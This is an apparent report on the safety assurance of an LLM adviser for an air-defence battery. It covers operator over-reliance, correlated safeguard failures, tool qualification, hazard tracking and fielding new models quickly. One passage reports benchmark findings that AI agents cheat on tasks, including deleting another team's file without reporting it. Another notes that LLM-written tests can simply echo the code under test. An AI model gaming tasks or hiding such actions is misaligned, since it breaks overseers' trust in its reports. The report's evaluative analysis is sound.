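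Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Medical experiments have produced much worse figures. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a test by Dratsch and colleagues. In the test, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

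Training does not reliably prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with a real LLM in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. Those who could consult answers with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who could consult error-free ones. The course was therefore not enough to prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

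Over-reliance depends heavily on who takes part and what task they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

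The LLM adviser would nearly always be right, and none of these experiments reproduces that. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. An LLM that makes one dangerously wrong recommendation in 1,000 would give each battery about two a year, so an operator could easily serve for months without seeing one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate LLM may therefore make its operator less watchful.

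Display design can help reduce over-reliance on the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The adviser's software could withhold its recommendation until the operator has entered a judgement, and require further identification if the two disagree. This would take a few seconds, which the crew may not have.

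### When the safeguards fail together

Suppose the LLM wrongly recommends "engage" once in 1,000 recommendations, the operator passes 20% of those errors, and the interlock misses 5% of what the operator passes. The chance of a mishap is the product of the three:

P(mishap) = P(LLM wrong) × P(operator passes it, given that the LLM is wrong) × P(interlock misses it, given that both have failed)

It is easy to forget the conditions after "given", but a program that measures each safeguard separately on ordinary cases and then multiplies the results is assuming that the failures are unrelated. The table compares that assumption with a case in which every failure has the same cause, a friendly aircraft whose transponder is not working. The LLM receives no friendly reply, the operator sees none on the screen, and the interlock has none to act on.

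| | Unrelated failures | Same missing signal |
|---|---|---|
| LLM wrongly recommends "engage" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operator passes the error | 20% | 80% |
| Interlock misses it | 5% | 90% |
| Mishaps per recommendation | 1 in 100,000 | 7.2 in 10,000 |
| Expected mishaps per battery in 10 years | 0.2 | About 14 |
| Expected mishaps across 50 batteries | 10 | 720 |

The percentages are invented but plausible. The operator's 20% is close to the public's 18.2% in the aircraft experiment, and 80% is about how often the inexperienced radiologists were wrong after a wrong suggestion.

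Even in the better column, an expected 0.2 mishaps means about an 18% chance of at least one in a battery's service life, which is still a High risk under the department's example figures. The system is far from safe enough, even though the operator and the interlock together stop 99 of every 100 wrong recommendations.

In practice, the missing signal would cause only some of the LLM's errors. Each battery can expect 20 errors in 10 years. If a share *s* of them involves silent aircraft, the expected number of mishaps is

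20 × [(1 − s) × 0.01 + s × 0.72] = 0.2 + 14.2s

If *s* is only 1.4%, the expected number of mishaps doubles. At 10% it is 1.6, eight times the figure for unrelated failures. The rare cases when everything fails together therefore contribute most of the risk, so a better interlock for ordinary cases would hardly change the total. A safeguard that uses different information would help more. For example, if a corridor block based on radar position stopped 90% of the engagements in the worse column, the 14 mishaps there would fall to 1.4.

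Safeguards have failed together like this in practice. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters after mistaking them for Iraqi gunships. According to EurAsian Times, the pilots had interrogated the helicopters electronically without success and had also tried to identify them by eye. These two checks may not be independent, because a pilot who has just received no friendly reply may well expect to see an enemy, which would make the visual check less reliable than it would be alone.

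### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should first ask for a trace of every input to the LLM, the operator and the interlock, back to its source sensor or document, because a statement that the safeguards are independent is not evidence. In the command post, the transponder reply reaches all three, and the airspace order reaches at least the LLM and the operator. The trace should also include power supplies, data links and clocks, because a fault in a shared one can disable several safeguards at once.

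The program should then remove or corrupt each shared source in turn and test all the safeguards together each time. Testers could switch off the transponder feed, load yesterday's order or delay the radar picture, and count how many wrong recommendations get past both the operator and the interlock. The operators should be ordinary crews under realistic time pressure, and the errors should be ones the frozen model makes, because obvious mistakes planted by the testers would be easier to spot.

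The number of trials is manageable. If the two safeguards' failures are unrelated, 1% of the LLM's errors get past both. By the 3/p rule, about 300 wrong recommendations with none getting through would support a claim that the true rate is below 1%. Operators who know that every recommendation is wrong would be unusually alert, so the testers should mix in correct ones. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the program needs 6,000 trials, or 120 for each battery. At the real error rate of one in 1,000, it would need 300,000, so the program will have to accept that operators will be somewhat more alert in the test than in real use, and allow for this in its estimate. It also needs about 300 errors for silent aircraft alone, since an average over all aircraft would hide the rate for the worst group.

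Finally, the reviewer should ask who can switch off the interlock. If crews may override it in wartime, its 5% miss rate applies only in peacetime, and the calculation for the first night of a war should exclude the interlock.

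## Using the model to produce code or hazard analyses

Most of the problems described so far come from running an LLM in the command post. An engineer can instead use one during development to write code for the battery or draft its hazard record, and install only the checked product. Robert, Ozkaya and Schmidt, in *Transforming Software Engineering and Software Acquisition with Large Language Models*, class the result as a conventional system built with AI-augmented techniques.

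When a model is used to write code, its weights never reach the battery, so nobody has to explain them. The battery receives ordinary source code, which engineers can read, trace and test. Under the standards, reviewers judge that code by the evidence about it, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM to write the code for the corridor block, the safeguard that stops an engagement when the track lies inside a friendly corridor. The block takes coordinates as input rather than radio reports, so people can specify exactly what the code must do.

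### When the LLM itself needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a team must *qualify* a tool, meaning show that it is dependable enough for its job, if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, which depend on what the tool does and on the level of the airborne software:

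| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

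TQL-1 is about as demanding as level A. The team would need detailed requirements for the LLM and coverage of its code, so the LLM would fail qualification for the same reasons it fails certification for use on board an aircraft.

But the team doesn't have to qualify the LLM if it fully verifies what the LLM produces. The precedent is compilers, which most teams leave unqualified because they test the compiled program against its requirements anyway.

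This exemption covers only the checks that people actually carry out. If a team has an LLM review the code and drops the human review, the LLM becomes a verification tool and must be qualified at TQL-5. That is nominally the easiest level, since the team only has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in the team's own environment. But the natural requirement for a reviewer is to find every departure from the low-level requirements, and an LLM that finds 95 of 100 doesn't meet it.

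IEC 61508 also grades development tools and has the strictest requirements for those whose output ends up in the running program. MIL-STD-882E has no comparable scheme, so the corridor block gets a control category and a criticality index like any other function, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### What the team must still show for the code

People have to be responsible for the requirements. If an LLM writes both the low-level requirements and the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an airspace order might give a corridor's ceiling as height above sea level while the radar gives height above the ground. If the LLM writes a requirement that compares the two numbers directly, and then code that does the same, checking the code against the requirement won't reveal the error. Someone has to compare the low-level requirement with the higher-level one and with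 a real airspace order.

**Traceability** lets reviewers catch the extras that LLMs tend to add. Suppose the LLM writes code that treats a missing height as zero, for robustness. No requirement asks for this, and a track at height zero is below the corridor, so the block would let the missile go. A reviewer who tries to link the line to a requirement will find none, and so discover the mistake.

For the objectives that require independence, the engineer who prompted the LLM counts as the developer, so someone else must do the checking. A second session of the same LLM is a poor substitute for a colleague because it may repeat the same error in interpreting the order, and relying on it makes qualification necessary again.

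High test coverage is now easy to achieve, which makes it less informative. An LLM that has to reach full MC/DC can read the code and write tests that expect whatever the code does. Those tests will pass even if the code is wrong. Robert and colleagues list incomplete tests among the known faults of LLM output, along with code that compiles but has the wrong meaning. A reviewer should therefore check that the expected result of each test came from the requirement, not from the code.

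### Machine-checked proof

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. DO-333, another companion to DO-178C, lets a team replace some reviews and tests with such proofs if the team justifies the method and its assumptions. But these proofs took too much work for nearly all teams. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

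That article, from 22 October, describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with huge numbers of odd inputs to find crashes. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of OSS-Fuzz testing had missed, and in some cases had to patch the code before it could complete the proof.

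The property is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the compiled code, when started from any of 239 test programs with any input under 64 MB, exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A battery with a different processor would need a different model, and a library function that none of the 239 programs calls has no guarantee.

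Within those bounds, a proof is far stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input, including those an enemy picks. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an LLM invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. A team relying on such a proof would qualify the checker, at TQL-5 or perhaps TQL-4, and could leave the LLM unqualified.

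The proof is still useful only if it covers the right property. A corridor block that always releases the missile never crashes, so it would pass every check in the October project. The program would need a proof that the block follows the corridor rule. Claude has produced at least one proof of this kind. OpenNET reports that it showed the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for that compression format. A corridor rule is much shorter than that standard, so the approach looks promising for interlocks.

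Even a proof that a program functions correctly can be worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. First, the proof checker may accept the proof even though the program's specification is empty. Second, the specification may have no connection to the requirement, which a simple program can partly detect by looking for a reference to the required definitions. Third, the specification may refer to the required definitions, but a definition may itself be wrong. If "inside a corridor" is defined so that it is true of every position, an automatic check for references will not detect the error.

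The transponder rule shows how ordinary such a mistake can be. If an engineer leaves out the condition that keeps "hold" in force while the radar track is unbroken, an LLM can correctly prove that the code follows the shortened rule. The interlock will then stop protecting a friendly helicopter 10 seconds after its last reply.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this being hard, but the example supports their conclusion. Wang, Farrell and colleagues, in *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, tried using an LLM to translate written requirements into formal properties for nine Lockheed Martin systems. Someone still has to read those properties and check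 whether they match the meaning of the requirements.

### Drafting a hazard analysis

A wrong entry in a hazard analysis is fairly easy to spot, but a missing one is harder to catch because there is no complete list of hazards to check the draft against.

Generative models are attractive for hazard analysis because of the volume of work involved. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions (four kinds for each) and 320 scenarios (four for each of those). In its method, engineers define the losses, the hazards and the control structure. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, receives all of this, including a picture of the control structure, and proposes 50 entries at a time. An engineer removes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing.

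Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy on an example from the *STPA Handbook*. They measured how many of the model's proposals an engineer accepted and how well the model linked entries, which shows how much it invented but not how much it missed. The handbook has been public since 2018, so the example may have been in the model's training data. Results were worse in earlier studies they cite, with about half of the output correct in one and less than half in another. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone. Both showed weaknesses, though ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive.

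Carmakers use a different method, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure and how easily a driver could control it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe an LLM tool called LASAR that suggests these ratings and gives reasons for them. Engineers in a small case study found it useful, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues are sceptical and think LLMs are better suited to identifying what can go wrong than to rating how bad it would be.

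*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* comes closest to a comparison with experts. It describes the same kind of assessment on a manufacturing case, using an LLM that worked in fixed stages, looked up safety knowledge and stopped for human review. This LLM identified better hazards than an off-the-shelf LLM did, and the experts spent less time than in a normal workshop. But its list was less complete than one produced by experts alone.

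Today's models are much stronger than the ones in most of these studies and would probably do better. The published results give no reliable figure for the share of hazards an LLM misses, so it is hard to say how much better.

A program can roughly estimate how many causes of a hazard its analysis has missed by having analysts and an LLM work separately. Suppose the analysts list 40 causes of a wrong "engage" and the LLM lists 30 valid ones, 20 of which the analysts also have. The analysts found two thirds of the LLM's causes. If they also found two thirds of all causes, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are on neither. This assumes that the analysts and the LLM miss causes independently. An LLM has learned from the same handbooks and accident reports as the analysts, so the number missed by both is probably higher than 10.

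The comparison works only if the analysts finish their own list before they see the LLM's. Starting from the LLM's draft would save more time, but people tend to correct a draft rather than think about what it lacks.

### NASA's objections to LLM-written safety cases

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for the science behind claims that LLMs can help with certification. They found 14 works, which they review in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Seven proposed using LLMs to write all or part of a safety argument, and six proposed using them to look for *defeaters*, the facts or objections that would undermine one. Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the proposed use works.

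Four of the works asked an LLM questions about the notation, such as how many elements a diagram has, although the answers are in online manuals. Six tested whether it could reproduce something that people had written. In one of those, an LLM was asked to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples predate the models' training and may have been included in it. They also object that the examples are small academic exercises that leave out most of what real certification involves. They conclude that nobody has demonstrated that the idea works.

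They also doubt that automation would save money. They argue that a safety case is expensive because of the thinking it requires, and that automation saves only the typing. Supervising an LLM is a different task from writing the argument, and nobody knows how well engineers do the supervising. Automation might even make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to cut short.

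Bloomfield (2025) counters, in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, that the people who would otherwise do this work often do it badly, as the Nimrod review found. Bloomfield expects that engineers must justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, likewise warn against rejecting LLM tools without good reason, but also against relying on them too much.

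A checker accepted Claude's proofs of 123 libraries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Graydon and Lehman's NASA critique that LLMs repeat patterns from their training data without regard for truth. Their point about supervision remains more convincing. Claude could make any number of mistakes on the way to a proof because the checker caught them all. But only readers can check a safety argument, and a more fluent model makes their job harder. Having an LLM look for flaws in an argument that people wrote is safer than having it write the argument. A bad objection takes up some of the team's time, and a missed flaw leaves them no worse off as long as they don't treat a lack of objections as approval.

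### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026) on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It applies to nearly all the software of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War (DoW). Early research and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

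The instruction encourages teams to use AI and treats AI-written code as "unverified input". This code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and reviewers must look explicitly for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

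Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. When someone discovers that a version tends to make a particular mistake, the program office can use these records to find the affected code.

These rules fit the standards well but are incomplete. DoW does not mention MIL-STD-882E, DO-178C or tool qualification, and its glossary does not define "safety-critical". It lists software safety as one of eight topics for requirements. It does not require the human who approves a change to be independent of the engineer who prompted the AI, and it sets no minimum depth of review. A program could therefore comply by having that same engineer read and approve the change.

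The safety standards still apply alongside the instruction, including MIL-STD-882E where a contract calls for it. A software team new to weapons might follow all 37 pages of the instruction and believe its safety work is finished. A contract for the corridor block should therefore name the standard, the criticality index and who may review the code.

### When people cannot keep up

Human review is the safeguard in all of these schemes, but LLMs write much faster than people read. Suppose a careful reviewer gets through 150 lines an hour. If an LLM writes 30,000 lines in a day, the reviewer needs 200 hours, or five working weeks. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to allow one week, and no one will be able to tell from the signature that the review was rushed.

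*Play*, guidance on AI workflows from the Pentagon's software site Code.mil, cites research on large code collections. The research found that organisations that adopted AI code generation quickly, without matching oversight, had more duplicated code and declining quality. This is a correlation, and hurried organisations may have had other problems. Still, DoW tells teams to "relentlessly identify and remove friction", which could lead them to cut oversight such as a five-week review.

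The worry is much less serious for small functions. At the same speed, a corridor block of 300 lines takes two hours to review. This is a good reason to keep safety-critical code small and separate from the rest, as designers should do anyway, and to reject more elaborate versions from an LLM. Proof also helps, because a reviewer can concentrate on a page of specification. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it, but the Pentagon's instruction still requires a human to approve the safety-critical parts.

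For larger systems, the program should measure whether review works. Before a review, someone can plant 20 errors in a copy of the code, preferably ones that LLMs made in earlier projects. If the reviewers find 16 of them and eight genuine errors, they probably caught about 80% of the genuine ones, which leaves about two. If they approve the code with 15 of the planted errors still in it, the review isn't working. Reviewers who expect planted errors will read more carefully than usual. That would distort a test of operators, but here the program can plant errors in every review and keep the benefit.

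## Keeping the hazard record valid when the model changes

Each test result for the air-defence adviser applies to one frozen model, and vendors release new models several times a year. The hazard record must state which version each result applies to and what happens to that result when the version changes.

### What the record must hold

The Department of Defense requires a "closed-loop" hazard tracking system but does not define the term. Engineers use the term for a record in which a hazard stays open until someone has verified the remedy and an official has accepted the remaining risk. Later evidence, such as a failed test or a mishap, reopens the hazard.

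The standard always requires eight kinds of data in a hazard record. Task 106, which applies only if the contract names it, adds nine more, plus any data on hazardous materials that the government asks for. One of the nine is the software release that the entry applies to. Without Task 106, a program could keep a compliant hazard record that doesn't identify the tested model, so a contract for an LLM should always name the task.

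The wording of the hazard also matters. Thacker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E: Hazard Tracking System Requirements and Options*, recommends describing a hazard's source, mechanism and outcome. In one of his examples, the source is poor visibility, the mechanism is a collision with an object, and the outcome is damage to a ship.

Here is a full record for the adviser, with invented entries. The last seven rows are additions that an LLM needs.

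| Field | Entry | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The battery treats a friendly helicopter as hostile | Mandatory text |
| Mishap | The battery shoots the helicopter down and its crew dies | Mandatory text |
| Risk assessments | Initial: Catastrophic, Frequent (High). Target: Catastrophic, Remote (Serious). Silent running, with no output to crews: Eliminated | Mandatory text |
| Possible measures | Remove "engage" from the outputs; transponder interlock; corridor block; no "engage" for silent aircraft outside corridors; training | Mandatory text |
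| Selected measures | Interlock 2.1; corridor block 1.4; silent-aircraft rule 1.0 | Mandatory text |
| Verification | 600,000 simulated cases without a wrong "engage"; 300 wrong recommendations from rejected models, none of which got past the crew and the safeguards | Mandatory text |
| Status | Open: measures verified, risk of fielding not yet accepted | Mandatory text |
| Risk acceptances | Silent running only: official's title, date, location of the signed form | Mandatory text |
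| System | Air-defence adviser | Task 106 |
| Subsystem | Recommendation function | Task 106 |
| Release | Adviser 3.2 | Task 106 |
| Requirement | Recommend "hold" when a radio report identifies the aircraft as friendly | Task 106 |
| System mode | Live operations | Task 106 |
| Causal factor | The LLM misreads a radio report | Task 106 |
| Effects | The operator sees "engage" and orders it | Task 106 |
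| Person responsible | Software safety lead, program office | Task 106 |
| Log | Every change to this record, with its date | Task 106 |
| Model | Vendor's version name; fingerprint of the weights file; numerical precision | LLM addition |
| Standing instructions (system prompt) | Version 12, with fingerprint | LLM addition |
| Retrieved documents | Airspace order of the day, with fingerprint; search software 5.0 | LLM addition |
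| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; three permitted outputs; context cleared after each recommendation | LLM addition |
| Hardware | Type of computer; inference program 7.3; one request at a time | LLM addition |
| Vendor filter | None on the local copy | LLM addition |
| Test set | Set 5, secret since March | LLM addition |

A *fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one digit of one weight changes the code, so a technician can check in seconds whether a battery is running the model that the testers used.

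The target rating follows from the verification row. By the 3/p rule, 600,000 cases without an error support an error rate below 5 in a million, or fewer than 0.1 wrong recommendations per battery in ten years. If fewer than one in 100 of those get past the crew and the safeguards, the chance of a mishap over the battery's life is below one in 1,000, which corresponds to a rating of Remote.

### Changes that reopen the record

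After fielding, the program office must keep the hazard record current through any change to the system, its interfaces, its users or its missions. The Department of Defense also wants procedures that keep safety staff informed of changes, for example by including them in configuration control. If the contract names Task 304, the contractor must examine every engineering change, including temporary ones, for new or altered hazards. A line added to the adviser's instructions for a two-week exercise therefore counts as a change.

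Evidence can also become invalid when the LLM has not changed. If a battery moves from an empty desert to the approaches of a busy airport, the model will receive a different mix of reports from the one on which its error rate was measured. Less experienced crews would not change the LLM's error rate, but they would invalidate the trials of how often operators catch its mistakes.

For changes to the adviser itself, the program has to sort its evidence case by case:

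| Change | Earlier evidence that survives | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Severity; control structure; separate tests of the interlock and corridor block; the test cases | Error rate; searches for dangerous wording; trials with crews |
| Edited standing instructions | The same, plus tests of the inference program and hardware | Error rate; searches; trials with crews if the errors look different |
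| New airspace order in the usual format | Everything, if the test cases covered many orders | A check that the search software finds the new order |
| New kind of document, or new search software | Tests of the LLM on correctly supplied text of a familiar kind | Tests of the whole path from document to recommendation |
| Vendor filter that blocks more text from the LLM | The limit on wrong "engage" recommendations | How often a needed "hold" goes missing |
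| Vendor filter that rewrites the input | Tests of the conventional safeguards | Error rate; searches |

Even a one-word edit to the instructions can shift every score the LLM computes, because the instructions are part of the context for every recommendation. Changes to the filter are easy to overlook because the filter is not part of the model. If a vendor tightens its filter against violent content, it could stop the adviser from answering when a radio report describes an attack.

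When the model changes, the old test results no longer apply, but the test cases can usually be reused. Writing 600,000 cases with reliable answers is expensive, whereas running them takes one computer about a week. If the new version also completes them without a wrong "engage", it has the same statistical support as the old one. The program can also store the old version's answers and list every case where the new version answers differently.

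If engineers see which test case failed and edit the instructions until it passes, that case no longer provides independent evidence, and they need fresh cases for that kind of error. A program also can't be sure its secret cases are still secret once it has sent them to a vendor's online service.

### How much carries over between versions

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, gives an idea of how much models from one vendor can differ. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

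Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, so anyone who had used one model's rate to estimate the other's would have been wrong by a factor of nearly eight. This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Neon is not necessarily Flash's successor. Cheating by an agent is also a different fault from misreading a radio report.

The rate sometimes barely changes from one model to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs for each model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. AISI treats its figures as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

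An unchanged failure rate would not make the old evidence valid, because two models can fail equally often on different inputs. A new version of the adviser might handle "rotary, no squawk, heading home" correctly but misread another phrase that the old version understood. The total number of failures would stay the same, but the list of known defects would be wrong. The program therefore needs a list of changed answers as well as the new total.

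### The case for fielding new models within 30 days

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that directs its chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

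The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for frontier models to be broadly available "without delay". In their critique, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the memorandum's text sets no number of days.

The Department of War argues that military AI is a race and that the side that learns faster will win. Because commercial models improve so quickly, it says, troops should not have to use ones that are months or years old. Operators who get new tools early can report problems within days, so developers can update the tools faster than an enemy adapts. On this view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in GovCIO's *Hegseth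 Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The White House adds that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians.

This is a serious argument, and part of it is about safety. If a new model would make a tenth as many wrong recommendations, each month with the old one leads to more deaths on average, and a slow approval process is partly responsible. But a program can learn whether the new model is better at the program's task only by testing it. Kane and Chaudhry also doubt that rushed evaluation would speed up real use, since operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They note that on 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved vendor of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity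 to evaluate them.

The services currently miss the 30-day target. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, before any hazard review. Courtney proposes matching the approval to the risk: 72 hours for office chatbots, 15 days for aids such as logistics tools, and a full assurance case for safety-critical AI, including targeting. The adviser would need the full case, for which Courtney sets no deadline.

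The strategy's wording may allow a program to receive the new model on the first day and test it while the batteries keep the old one. The strategy calls for arrangements that *enable* deployment within 30 days, but does not expressly order every weapon program to switch.

### What a 30-day retest could show

For an adviser that already has an accepted hazard record, a useful retest would fit into a month:

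| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Install the model, record all fingerprints, and repeat 1,000 cases to confirm that the answers do not vary |
| 3–10 | Run the 600,000 secret cases and list every changed answer |
| 3–14 | Replay known dangerous phrases and search for new ones |
| 11–24 | Show crews 6,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, with the interlock and corridor block running |
| 25–30 | Update the hazard record, have an independent team review it, and decide |

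The crew trials have the tightest schedule because each battery must handle about nine recommendations a day on top of its normal duties. The simulator, the test cases and the crews' schedules must be ready before the vendor releases the model.

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a 2 June 2026 order under which the government asks developers to share certain models with it up to 30 days before other partners get them. Weapon programs could have twice as long for testing if they received this early access, but the order does not guarantee it to them.

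If the retest goes well, the program could show that the new model's error rate on simulated cases is still below 5 in a million and that the safeguards still stop at least 99% of its errors. Those results would be good grounds for keeping the existing rating but much weaker grounds for approving a first version, because the retest reuses the hazard analysis, safeguards and test set from earlier work, along with any mistakes in them.

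A month in the field adds little evidence. All 50 batteries request about 8,200 recommendations in 30 days. If the new model ran silently for that time without a dangerous error, the result would support a dangerous-error rate below one in 2,700, which is more than 70 times weaker than the bound from simulation. A two-week trial also cannot show how crews behave after six months of correct advice. The analysis of learned behaviour that the level of rigor requires would still be missing, and more time would not supply it.

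The schedule also assumes that the new model passes its tests. If the LLM recommends "engage" for a friendly helicopter on day 9, engineers can edit its instructions and rerun everything on ten computers in 17 hours, but they will need new test cases for that kind of error. If the fault turns up during the crew trials, there is no time for another round, and the program has to keep the old model past the thirtieth day. The program should write this into its plan before the test begins, before anyone is under pressure to explain the failure away.

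### What the vendor can withhold

MIL-STD-882E gives the government *government purpose rights* in everything in the hazard record, and in the studies, analyses, test data and notes that the contractor produces for that record under the contract. The government can use this material and share it with other contractors for government work. But the vendor of a commercial LLM collected its training data and wrote its internal change notes before the contract existed, so these rights do not cover them. Courtney adds that the government often buys commercial products under the vendor's own licence, which may limit use to one program or one environment.

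As a remedy, Courtney proposes an *AI bill of materials*, a package of documents that would accompany each model and describe the model, the data, the training history, any components from other developers, the software the model depends on, the results of attack tests, and the government's rights in each part. For the adviser, the program could write the sections on its own software and tests. The vendor would have to supply the training history and might refuse.

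Missing change notes do limited harm if the program has a good test set, because even a note such as "improved handling of abbreviations" would not show which radio reports the new version reads differently. The program should assume that anything may have changed and rerun all the cases. It still needs to be told that the model has changed.

The White House policy for speeding up AI deployment also helps the safety engineer, because it calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House also ordered standard methods for testing and sustaining AI systems, due for internal review by 3 October. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects such principles to become contract requirements. A vendor might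 not regard a filter adjustment as material, so the contract for the adviser should define the word. One workable definition is any change that could alter the answer to any possible input.

The program also needs its own copy of the weights. The Department of Defense requires the government to keep the system configuration supporting each risk acceptance for the life of the system. If the adviser runs on a vendor's service and the vendor retires that model version, the government may have only the version's name and be unable to reproduce a recommendation that led to a death.

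### Incident reports

A hazard record can stay valid only if information from the field reaches it. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a reporting program that a House subcommittee included in its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 27 May. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report incidents under legal protection. The protection is thin because it ensures only that a contractor will not lose business solely because of a report made in good faith. The draft also does not specify who would have to report.

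The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, has a more technical definition. It covers unauthorised changes to model files, standing instructions, retrieved documents and safety filters, nearly the same items the adviser's record has to track. It would not cover an authorised edit that goes wrong. The bill would also require logs and continuous monitoring for AI that recommends targets.

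In early June 2026, both texts were proposals before the armed services committees. Unless Congress enacts one, a program has to write the duty to report into its own contract.

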